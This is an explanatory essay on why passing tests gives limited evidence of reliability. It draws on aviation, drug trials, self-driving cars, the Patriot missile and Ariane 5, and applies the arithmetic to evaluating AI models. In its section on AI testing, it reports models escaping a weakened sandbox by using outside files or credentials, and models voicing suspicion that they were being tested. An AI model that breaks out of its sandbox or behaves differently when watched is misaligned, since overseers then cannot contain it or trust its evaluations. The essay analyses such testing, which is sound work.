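# Engineered systems that passed their tests and failed in use, and the lessons for AI development

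## What a passed test shows

Test-driven engineering is the practice of building a system, testing it, fixing what fails, and trusting it mainly because it passes its tests. Much of modern technology reaches the public this way. Aircraft makers fly prototypes before carrying passengers, drug companies run trials before selling a drug, and software firms run thousands of automatic checks on each new version. The practice has mostly served people well, but systems in aviation, spaceflight, medicine, civil engineering and software have repeatedly passed their builders' tests and then failed in service.

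Companies that build artificial intelligence now depend on a similar practice, iterative AI development, which uses repeated cycles of training, testing, release and correction to make AI systems safe. How much we can trust this process depends on what a passed test is evidence of, and computer scientists had worked out much of the answer by 1970.

Test-driven engineering is different from test-driven development (TDD), which is a way of writing computer programs. Kent Beck's *Canon TDD* describes TDD in five steps. The programmer lists the situations the new code should handle, turns one item into an automatic test, then changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass, tidies the design if necessary, and repeats the process until the list is empty. Beck wants the programmer to be confident that the old behaviour still works, that the new behaviour works too, and that the code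 is ready for the next change. Using TDD does not commit a team to the view that a finished product is safe because its tests pass. A team can write all its code by TDD and still require a great deal of other evidence before release, and an aircraft maker can rely on test-driven engineering without using TDD.

### Verification and validation

Engineers check a system in two ways. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, the written list of what it must do. Validation checks that the specification described the right system. According to NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, engineers verifying a product must produce objective evidence that it meets every "shall" statement in its requirements document. To validate the product, they must show that it works as customers and users expect in its intended environment, with the real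 operators if possible.

A hospital pump might be required to deliver five millilitres an hour, accurate to two per cent. If engineers measure the flow and find it within those limits, the pump passes verification. It still fails validation if nurses cannot read its display in a darkened ward, and more flow measurements will not reveal that problem. NASA acknowledges that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation, which leads to redesign, delay and occasionally the loss of the whole project. Its main remedy is to describe early on how people will operate the system, and to keep revising that description.

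That remedy has a limit, because someone has to imagine the operation first. NASA's validation covers the conditions engineers expect, and its qualification testing adds the worst loads and surroundings the system has to survive, but both depend on conditions that somebody wrote down. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system is correct only under assumed conditions, such as fog for a self-driving car's cameras, so a good specification depends on foreseeing the full range of situations in which people will use the system. The paper adds that verification and validation both tend to examine components, and that neither generally captures how a complex system behaves in real use. This is too harsh as a description of NASA's handbook, which requires validation at every level up to the complete system. It is a fairer description of AI, where developers often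 report a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) as though it settled the safety of the product built around the model. Kroll and colleagues consider good scores necessary but not sufficient.

A system's conditions of use are the inputs, surroundings, durations, scale and people it meets in service. A test programme covers only a small part of these conditions, and the size of that part can be calculated.

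### Why every test programme is a sample

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Programmers have quoted the remark ever since, usually without the calculation that led up to it. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers (each stored as 27 zeros and ones). Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so testing the circuit on all 2^54 possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra recalculated the time at about 16,000 multiplications a second and got 30,000 years.

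Computers have since become much faster, and at a billion tests a second Dijkstra's circuit would need only about seven months. But the numbers have grown too. A routine that takes two 64-bit inputs, which is an ordinary thing for a program on a laptop to contain, has a far larger set of cases:

- Each input can take 2^64 values, so there are 2^64 × 2^64 = 2^128 pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38.
- At 10^9 tests a second, checking every pair takes about 3.4 × 10^29 seconds.
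- A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the job takes about 10^22 years.

That is several hundred billion times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would still need 10^16 years. A decade of testing at a billion tests a second would cover about one pair in 10^21.

Dijkstra also observed that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of all possible multiplications in its working life. Its users still needed every possible multiplication to be right, because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. The cases the testers tried and the cases the users will meet are both tiny samples from the same enormous set, and they may hardly overlap. People who trust the system because it passed its tests are inferring from the first sample to the second, and that inference can be good only if the untried cases resemble the tried ones in whatever makes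 the system fail.

For many physical objects, there are good reasons to expect untested cases to resemble tested ones. A sound beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. We can't assume this of software, because a program can handle one number correctly and the next one wrongly for no reason visible from outside. Dijkstra warned that testers could miss whole classes of critical cases, and doubted that automatic test-case generators, a popular proposal at the time, would help much.

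The famous remark does not hold where the set of inputs is small enough to test in full, because the tests then establish that no faults remain in the behaviour tested. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay by the software writer Hillel Wayne, gives the example of a function that handles dates. Nobody can test every possible date, but a modern computer can test the roughly seven million dates within 10,000 years of today in moments, though the result covers only the dates in that range.

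Ron Jeffries, an advocate of the school of programming to which TDD belongs, objects to the remark more broadly. He calls it formally correct but completely misleading. Inspection and formal proof cannot give certainty that a program has no errors either, he argues, yet all of these techniques, including testing, can "at some cost" reduce errors to whatever level the customer wants. He is right that the other techniques also fall short of certainty, and testing can be useful without it, just as people fly in aircraft that are not certain to be safe. But the amount of testing needed depends on the level of reliability the customer wants. A modest level takes a modest amount of testing, while a very demanding one can require more failure-free trials than anyone could run.

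Dijkstra's solution was to examine how the system works inside instead of treating it as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs. An engineer who understands how a multiplier works can reason that if certain cases come out right, all the others must, so a handful of tests can support a claim about 2^54 cases. The reasoning has to be rigorous because large programs have many parts. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components has a probability p of being correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly p^N. For 1,000 components, that is about 37 per cent if each is 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, and about one in 23,000 if each is 99 per cent likely. The formula treats the components as independent, which real ones seldom are, but it explains why high confidence in each part can justify very little confidence in the whole.

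### How developers test and release AI models

Developers build frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, through a form of test-driven engineering. They train a model by adjusting a very large number of internal numerical settings until it does well on examples and tasks. Then, usually before release, they run evaluations, which test what the model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations measure skills that could be dangerous if misused. Others place the model in a staged situation to see whether it misbehaves. In red teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour by any means they can think of.

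Test results influence how a company releases a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards as a result. Had the evaluators not found this skill, they would have had weaker evidence that Astra lacked it, because tests can miss a skill just as, in Dijkstra's observation, they can miss bugs.

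Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluation groups METR and Frontier Design examined the model before its release. OpenAI gives outside evaluators more access. Under agreements described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and one of the four firms will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

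A model release comes with a system card, a long public document about the model and its test results. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, ten weeks before it released version 5.2 of both models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), goes through the card for the newer version, which has chapters on biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards and the model's safety when it carries out tasks by itself as an agent. Anthropic both built the model and wrote the card, and Mowshowitz disputes its treatment of one of the risks from autonomous AI.

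Testing continues after people start to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public, with monitoring during use and a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's risk assessments also draw on expert advice, experience with other released models and investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long-running tasks. This use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the training.

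### A model without a full specification

The multiplier had a complete specification, because every pair of numbers has one right product, which anyone can work out and compare with the output. Most of what people ask of an AI model, such as advice on whether to leave a job, has no such standard. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that developers cannot write all human values and intentions down as rules, because there is no single moral norm and much depends on context and culture. Companies do publish partial specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and testers can check a model against them. But a person or another model has to judge whether a given answer complied, and that judgement can be wrong.

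The conditions of use are just as hard to write down. A message of 100 words, from a vocabulary of only 10,000, can take 10^400 forms. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to test. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Nadine Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) want developers to build a "test space", a structured map of the conditions under which a system has to succeed, and to file each failure under the condition it exposed. They call this test-driven AI development, a third meaning of that term. Their open research questions include how to discover those conditions and how to represent them. Developers would already have much of the map if they had full specifications.

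Dijkstra's solution is also mostly unavailable for now. Programmers wrote the code that trains the model, but nobody designed the behaviour that training produces, so engineers have no design from which to argue that if the tested cases work, the rest must too. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, are trying to supply part of what is missing.

Ordinary engineering still applies to AI. Kroll and colleagues object to treating it as an alien technology for which people must invent safety from scratch, and their objection is reasonable for the system around the model. A company can specify which computers a model may reach, who can switch it off and who receives the alarm, and can test these in the usual way. The specification is incomplete for the model's own behaviour, which is also where developers rely most on evaluations.

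### When does the cycle justify trust?

Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. In most of them, a model could complete its task only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security. The fall shows a cycle of testing and fixing going well, and it is good evidence about those scenarios. Applying the result to a different task on a real network, with a user who has made a mistake, requires an inference of the kind Dijkstra described. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

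Whether a cycle of testing and fixing justifies trust in a system depends on what the system will be trusted to do. A record that amply supports using a model to draft letters may be far too thin for letting it run a power grid. Someone judging such a record can start by calculating how much testing the claim needs, then check whether the test conditions match the conditions of use and whether the test itself can be trusted. Parts that pass separately can fail together, so the next step is to look for a test of the assembled system with the people who run it. The repair history then shows which faults repeated fixing has removed and which it has left in place. After release, it matters whether the makers watch the system in use and widen access in stages. That helps only where a failure leaves room for another attempt, so the assessor also has to find out whether any step must work the first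 time. Finally, the assessor needs to know what evidence there is besides tests.

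## Work out how much testing the claim needs

Nobody can test a claim that a system is safe until someone states it as a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per unit of use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that the right unit depends on the system's job. A flight-control computer works continuously, so engineers count its failures per hour. A reactor's emergency shutdown system operates only when something goes wrong, so they ask how often it would fail when needed. The unit might be a mile for a car, a patient for a drug, or a conversation for an AI model.

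The more a system will be used, the lower its failure rate must be. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours (10^-9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, because the fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

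### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. The chance of failure per trial, p, could still be above zero, because a system that fails occasionally will often get through a short test. The rule of three gives the highest value of p that the clean record leaves plausible:

- If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n.
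- A clean run becomes implausible, by the usual convention, when its chance falls to 5 per cent. So we set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
- Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 100 clean trials, the exact upper limit is 2.95 per cent and the rule gives 3. The true rate may be far below this limit, or even zero. To find how many clean trials a claim needs, we divide three by the failure rate that the claim allows. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure of three for 95 per cent confidence, and 4.6 for 99 per cent.

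| Highest failure rate the claim allows | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

If the system fails during the test, the claim needs more testing. With one failure the 95 per cent limit becomes about 4.7/n, and with two it becomes 6.3/n. The table also shows the best case. Ladkin and Littlewood allow the calculation only if the testers notice every failure and future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as the tested ones. They warn that developers who hope to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and read off a safety rating generally won't succeed.

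### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA engineers, applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a failure probability of 10^-9 in a 10-hour mission, or 10^-10 per hour. A system that only just met this target would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the wait to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to about 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

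Even these figures understate the testing needed. Butler and Finelli ended the test at the first failure to keep it as short as possible, and they point out that a single failure gives a very unreliable estimate. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence would take 3 × 10^10 hours of testing without a failure. Butler and Finelli also found that reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the faults already found and repaired, save nowhere near enough time.

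Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a Bayesian route. In Bayesian statistics, an observer begins with a range of beliefs about the failure rate and revises them as evidence comes in. Imagine one who starts with no opinion, treating every possible rate as equally plausible, and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without failing. High failure rates now look less likely, since they would probably have produced a failure. If we average over the rates that remain plausible, the chance that the system will run for a further t hours is

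t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a thousand hours without failure support only even odds of surviving another thousand. The same formula gives a 91 per cent chance of surviving another 100 hours, but only a 9 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000. Even odds of surviving another billion hours require a billion hours of testing without failure.

Engineers often have good reasons for confidence before any test, such as a proven design or a simple mechanism. But Littlewood and Strigini show how heavily a conclusion can depend on that prior confidence. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the conclusion already. A thousand hours without failure provide almost no evidence for distinguishing a system that lasts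 a million hours from one that lasts a hundred thousand, because both would very probably pass.

Some people concluded that numbers are useless here. The aviation software guidelines of the time, DO-178B, prescribed careful development practices and set no numerical target for software errors, on the ground that nobody could measure them well enough. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that their own argument had been cited to defend this approach. They also report that some practitioners they respect think assigning probabilities to design faults wastes effort and invites self-delusion. They reply that someone still has to decide which practices make accidents rarer, and that this is a question about probabilities. They think that if the calculation shows engineers have limited grounds for confidence before a system enters service, the public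 is better off knowing.

The aviation industry can reasonably answer that the service records of recent airliners bore out their makers' earlier claims, so competent engineers can judge reliability well. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) acknowledges this, but points out that the engineers of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost, were no less competent. It distinguishes achieving very high reliability, which some systems plainly have done, from demonstrating it before a system enters service.

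By 2011 computers had become cheap enough to run very long simulated tests, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this had moved the limits of what testing could show. They thought that doubt would then shift to the test equipment and to the method of deciding whether each answer is correct. A billion simulated hours are weak evidence if the simulator and the program are based on the same misunderstanding. The lowest failure rate that anyone can show depends on the system and on the evidence that people can feasibly collect, and Littlewood and Strigini rejected a reading of their earlier paper that set it at a fixed figure, such as one in 10,000 demands.

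### Three million hours before a blackout

On 14 August 2003, 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada lost power. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how software contributed. Three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down, but the alarm program at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had already failed without any sign. The operators trusted their screens and discounted phone calls warning that the grid was in trouble.

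The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes reach the same data at the wrong moment. Here both processes got permission to write at once, which corrupted the data, and the alarm program went into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. Engineers at GE Energy, which made the software, took about eight weeks to find the fault in roughly a million lines of code. Mike Unum, a manager there, said the company had tested exhaustively and that the software had run for more than three million hours without anything triggering the fault.

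GE's three million hours without a failure put the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at one per million hours, by the rule of three. For one control room running around the clock, that limit is one failure in 114 years. But more than 100 utilities used the product. If each ran a single system, together they accumulated about 876,000 hours a year, so GE's record was compatible with nearly one such failure a year somewhere among its customers. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, there was about an even chance that all of them would get through the next three and a half years without one.

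Hours were probably also the wrong unit. According to The Register, an unusual combination of events and alarm conditions on the grid triggered the fault. An alarm system is needed most in an emergency, and most of those three million hours must have been quiet. Counting the grid disturbances that the software had handled correctly would have given a much smaller number and a better guide.

Unum doubted that more testing would have revealed the fault, and the arithmetic supports him if "more testing" means more of the same kind. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to design robust software. Both can be right, because a different program design might have ruled out a fault too rare for ordinary testing to find.

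### Harms too rare for a drug trial

Drug trials face the same limit, but with far fewer tests, because each test requires a person. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none suffers liver failure, the true risk could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million patients. A company would have to give the drug to 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. A single case of liver failure might not show that the drug was the cause, because people sometimes develop it without taking the drug.

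Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, went on sale in the United States as Rezulin in 1997. None of the 2,510 patients who took it in the North American trials went into liver failure. By the rule of three, that result rules out only rates above about one in 840, with 95% confidence. Once the drug was on sale, doctors reported dozens of cases of liver failure, and its maker withdrew it in March 2000.

The trials had contained a warning, though. According to the drug's label, 48 of the 2,510 patients on troglitazone, or 1.9 per cent, had blood levels of a liver enzyme more than three times the upper limit of normal, a sign of damaged liver cells. Among patients on placebo, it was 3 of 475, or 0.6 per cent. Nobody could calculate the rate of liver failure from those numbers, because most people with raised enzymes recover. But a milder, more common event had shown up in trials that were far too small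 to measure liver failure. Tracking such events is one of the few ways around the rule of three, and the makers of self-driving cars have come to depend on it.

### RAND's 275 million miles and Waymo's record

In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether test driving could show that self-driving cars are safe. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and RAND put their death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it does no worse. This figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing three by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

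Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the better cars about 44. Chance alone easily moves a count of 44 by six or seven in either direction, so a gap of 11 is only just convincing. The paper argues that the bell-curve statistics behind such estimates are inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

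When RAND published its estimate, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016). That was less than half a per cent of the distance RAND estimated was needed. RAND concluded that nobody could test-drive the cars enough before selling them to the public.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in American cities, has almost reached the figure of 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that 50 million of those miles came in the latest quarter. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million within about a week.

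However, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news article based on federal crash reports, describes a death during those miles. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. It is hard to blame the Waymo car, but RAND's benchmark counts every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. If it was the only death, the best estimate of Waymo's rate is about 0.37 per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate, but the 95 per cent upper limit is 1.75, which is still above the human rate. Waymo would need a total of about 435 million miles with no further death to bring that limit down to the human rate of 1.09. Clubic notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

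The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Even after allowing for chance, Waymo's rate is very unlikely to be more than a seventh of the human one. For crashes causing any injury, Waymo had about 182, and human drivers would have had about 1,023.

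Waymo chose the method and did the calculations, but it publishes the data and takes its crash counts from reports that it must file with the federal road safety agency. It leaves a crash out of the serious category if it cannot get the police report in time, so the count of 3 may rise. IIHS, the research institute of America's motor insurers, independently examined about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* and reached a similar conclusion. Clubic reports that the study found 68 per cent fewer crashes than for human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, although the crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher.

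A low rate of serious injury probably implies a low rate of death, since the two usually have the same causes. It would be strange for a car that avoids nineteen in twenty serious crashes to kill more people than human drivers do. The inference is weakest for failures unlike ordinary crashes, such as a faulty update that makes many cars fail on the same day. RAND was right that this kind of evidence would come after deployment. Waymo gathered nearly all of it by carrying passengers, after deciding on other grounds that the cars were safe enough.

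### Ten thousand clean conversations

Suppose a developer tests an AI model in 10,000 conversations for a particular failure, such as giving usable instructions for making a poison, and the model passes every time. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the public has a billion conversations a day with the model, it could fail up to 300,000 times a day.

The true number may be zero, but passing the test doesn't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails thousands of times a day. Ten thousand conversations would also be a large test for many kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's sandbox evaluation used just over 1,800 scenarios. If its model had passed all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate would have been about one in 600. To bring the limit down to one failure a day at a billion conversations a day, a developer would need three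 billion test conversations without a failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, proposes a way to get more information from a small test. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it picks its words partly at random. The chance that a query will produce the unwanted behaviour is called its elicitation probability. An ordinary test asks each question once and records a pass or a fail, so it can rarely distinguish a query with one chance in 200 of producing the behaviour from a query with one chance in a trillion. Both will nearly always pass. Jones and colleagues instead measure the probability, either by asking repeatedly or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. They find many queries where it is below 1 per cent but above zero.

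Most of the danger in a large release comes from the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues study those. The most dangerous 1 per cent of queries indicate the worst to expect among 100 queries, and the most dangerous 0.01 per cent indicate the worst to expect among 10,000. They find that these extremes grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, and they extend the pattern to numbers of queries larger than their sample.

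For example, suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a probability of 10^-8 of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^-4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^-2, and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of 10^-1. A developer who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

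Jones and colleagues used as few as 900 queries in their tests to forecast the risk across as many as 90,000. For misuse, 86 per cent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is loose by the standards of most engineering, but it improves on the rule of three, which gives every model that passes 900 queries the same ceiling of one in 300. Small elicitation probabilities, like the liver enzymes, are a measurable sign of something too rare to observe directly.

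The method still depends on somebody naming the behaviour in advance and on the public's queries resembling the sampled ones, and either condition may fail. The forecast doesn't cover a user who invents a new way of tricking the model. The size of the extrapolation is also a problem, because a billion queries a day is more than 10,000 times the largest number on which Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts.

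### When the sums are kinder

Many systems do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The protection software at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Littlewood reports that the software's original target was one failure in 10,000 demands. The experts who assessed it thought the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and a reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that this was enough. The station also has a much simpler backup system without software. Demonstrating a rate of one in 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and demonstrating one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the Sizewell software after the station was licensed.

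Testing also takes less time if a system can process inputs faster than it receives them in use. Butler and Finelli worked out how long their aircraft-grade target would take to test if each test lasted a tenth of a second. A flight-control system handles ten inputs a second, so testing it would take over a million years. A system that receives one input an hour would need about 32 years, and one that receives one a day would need only 16 months, because the tests can run without the waits between inputs. They warn that slow systems usually take longer over each input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. The same is true of AI models. A company able to serve a billion conversations a day could, in principle, run three billion test conversations with three days' worth of its computing power, but judging the answers could take much longer.

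Testers can also make a suspected fault more common. GE's engineers, who by then knew there was a fault to find, eventually reproduced the alarm failure by inserting delays into the program while they fed it alarms. The delays lengthened the window, normally milliseconds, in which the two processes could collide. The fault had not appeared in three million hours of ordinary running.

Failure rates are easiest to establish when failures do little harm, because the developer can let them happen and count them. If a model that drafts letters produces a useless draft once in 1,000 attempts, the user can simply ask again. A test of 10,000 drafts would turn up about ten bad ones, enough to put the rate below about 1.7 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, and the developer could see what went wrong in each. After release, evidence accumulates faster than it ever has for an aircraft maker. A widely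 used model has three billion conversations in three days, and its developer may learn more from them about mistakes that users notice and can correct than from any test it could have run beforehand. But where a failure could kill someone, testing is meant to make those conversations safe before they take place.

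## Check that the test conditions match the conditions of use

The rule of three applies only if the trials resemble what the system will meet in service. If they differ from it in some way that affects failure, running more of them does not help. Suppose that 99 per cent of a system's use resembles its tests and 1 per cent does not. The failure rate in service is then

0.99 × (failure rate in tested conditions) + 0.01 × (failure rate in untested conditions).

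A million trials without a failure put the failure rate in the tested conditions below about 3 in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. They provide no information about untested conditions, where the system might fail every time. If untested conditions make up about 1 per cent of use, the overall failure rate could still be about one in 100, and a billion clean trials in the same tested conditions would not lower that figure.

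Engineers can miss a gap between test conditions and conditions of use even when they test thoroughly. They may vary the temperature, vibration and load but not the one condition that matters, perhaps because it has always been the same before. In three well-documented failures, that condition was how long the system ran in the first, which rocket carried it in the second, and how many people used it at once in the third.

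### A hundred hours at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery, which has a radar, a control computer and interceptor missiles, was protecting the air base there but did not fire at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the way the computer handled time.

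Engineers designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. A battery would run for only a few hours in one place, then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries mostly stayed in fixed positions and defended against Scuds, which fly at about five times the speed of sound. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

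Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. In binary it is 0.000110011001100..., with the pattern repeating for ever, and the computer had only 24 bits in which to store it. GAO's figures fit a value cut off after 23 binary places:

- Multiplying 0.1 by 2^23 gives 838,860.8. Cutting it off there keeps 838,860 and drops the 0.8.
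- The stored value is therefore too small by 0.8 ÷ 2^23, or about 9.54 × 10^-8.
- In 100 hours the clock counts 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million tenths of a second.
- The clock error is 3.6 million × 9.54 × 10^-8, or about 0.34 seconds.

The computer used the time to predict where the radar should look next for an approaching missile. The predicted patch of sky was called the "range gate", and if the radar found the object there, this confirmed that the object was a Scud. GAO found that the gate drifted away from the target in proportion to the target's speed and how long the computer had been running.

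| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target lay outside the gate. If the Army had tested a battery a thousand times, for four hours each time, the clock error would never have exceeded 0.014 seconds, a shift of about 27 metres. This fault would therefore have caused no failures. By the rule of three, those 4,000 hours without a failure would seem to put the failure rate below one in 1,300 hours, but any battery that ran for a day without a restart would have been useless against Scuds.

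The Army learned of the problem from Israeli field data, which it received on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. The data showed that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders had decided against using them for fear that they might shut the system down. Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. GAO calculated this by proportion. If eight hours produce a shift of 20 per cent, 20 hours produce the 50 per cent shift at which the system loses its target.

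On 21 February the Army warned Patriot users about "very long run times" but did not specify a length. Restarting the system would have reset the clock and taken no more than 90 seconds. According to GAO, the new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), which draws on Army documents, reports that the software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but also reports that nobody installed it on the battery's computer until after the attack.

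*Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, blames a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. It recommends iterative development, with users involved from the start. The Patriot's history partly supports that advice. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, and field use exposed a fault that short tests could not have shown. But nobody had calculated the 20-hour limit, which the soldiers at Dhahran needed to know before the new software arrived.

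### The first flight of Ariane 5

Engineers often reuse a part because it has worked well. Its record is evidence, but how strong that evidence is for a new system depends on the conditions the part will operate under there.

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The heads of the European and French space agencies immediately set up an independent inquiry (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996), chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), reconstructs the accident from flight data and two guidance units recovered near the launch site.

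Each guidance unit measured the rocket's movements and sent the measurements to the main computer, which steered. The units and their software were almost the same as those on the older Ariane 4. One part of the program calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value had always stayed well below this limit. Ariane 5 took a different path, on which horizontal speed built up five times faster, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert. The program had no instructions for handling this error, so the unit shut down, as its specification required after any error of this type.

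Ariane 5 carried a backup guidance unit, but it ran the same software as the active unit and had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Lions found that the Ariane programme had concentrated on random hardware faults, for which an identical spare is a sensible remedy, but such a spare gives no protection against a design error it shares. After the active unit failed too, the main computer treated its diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

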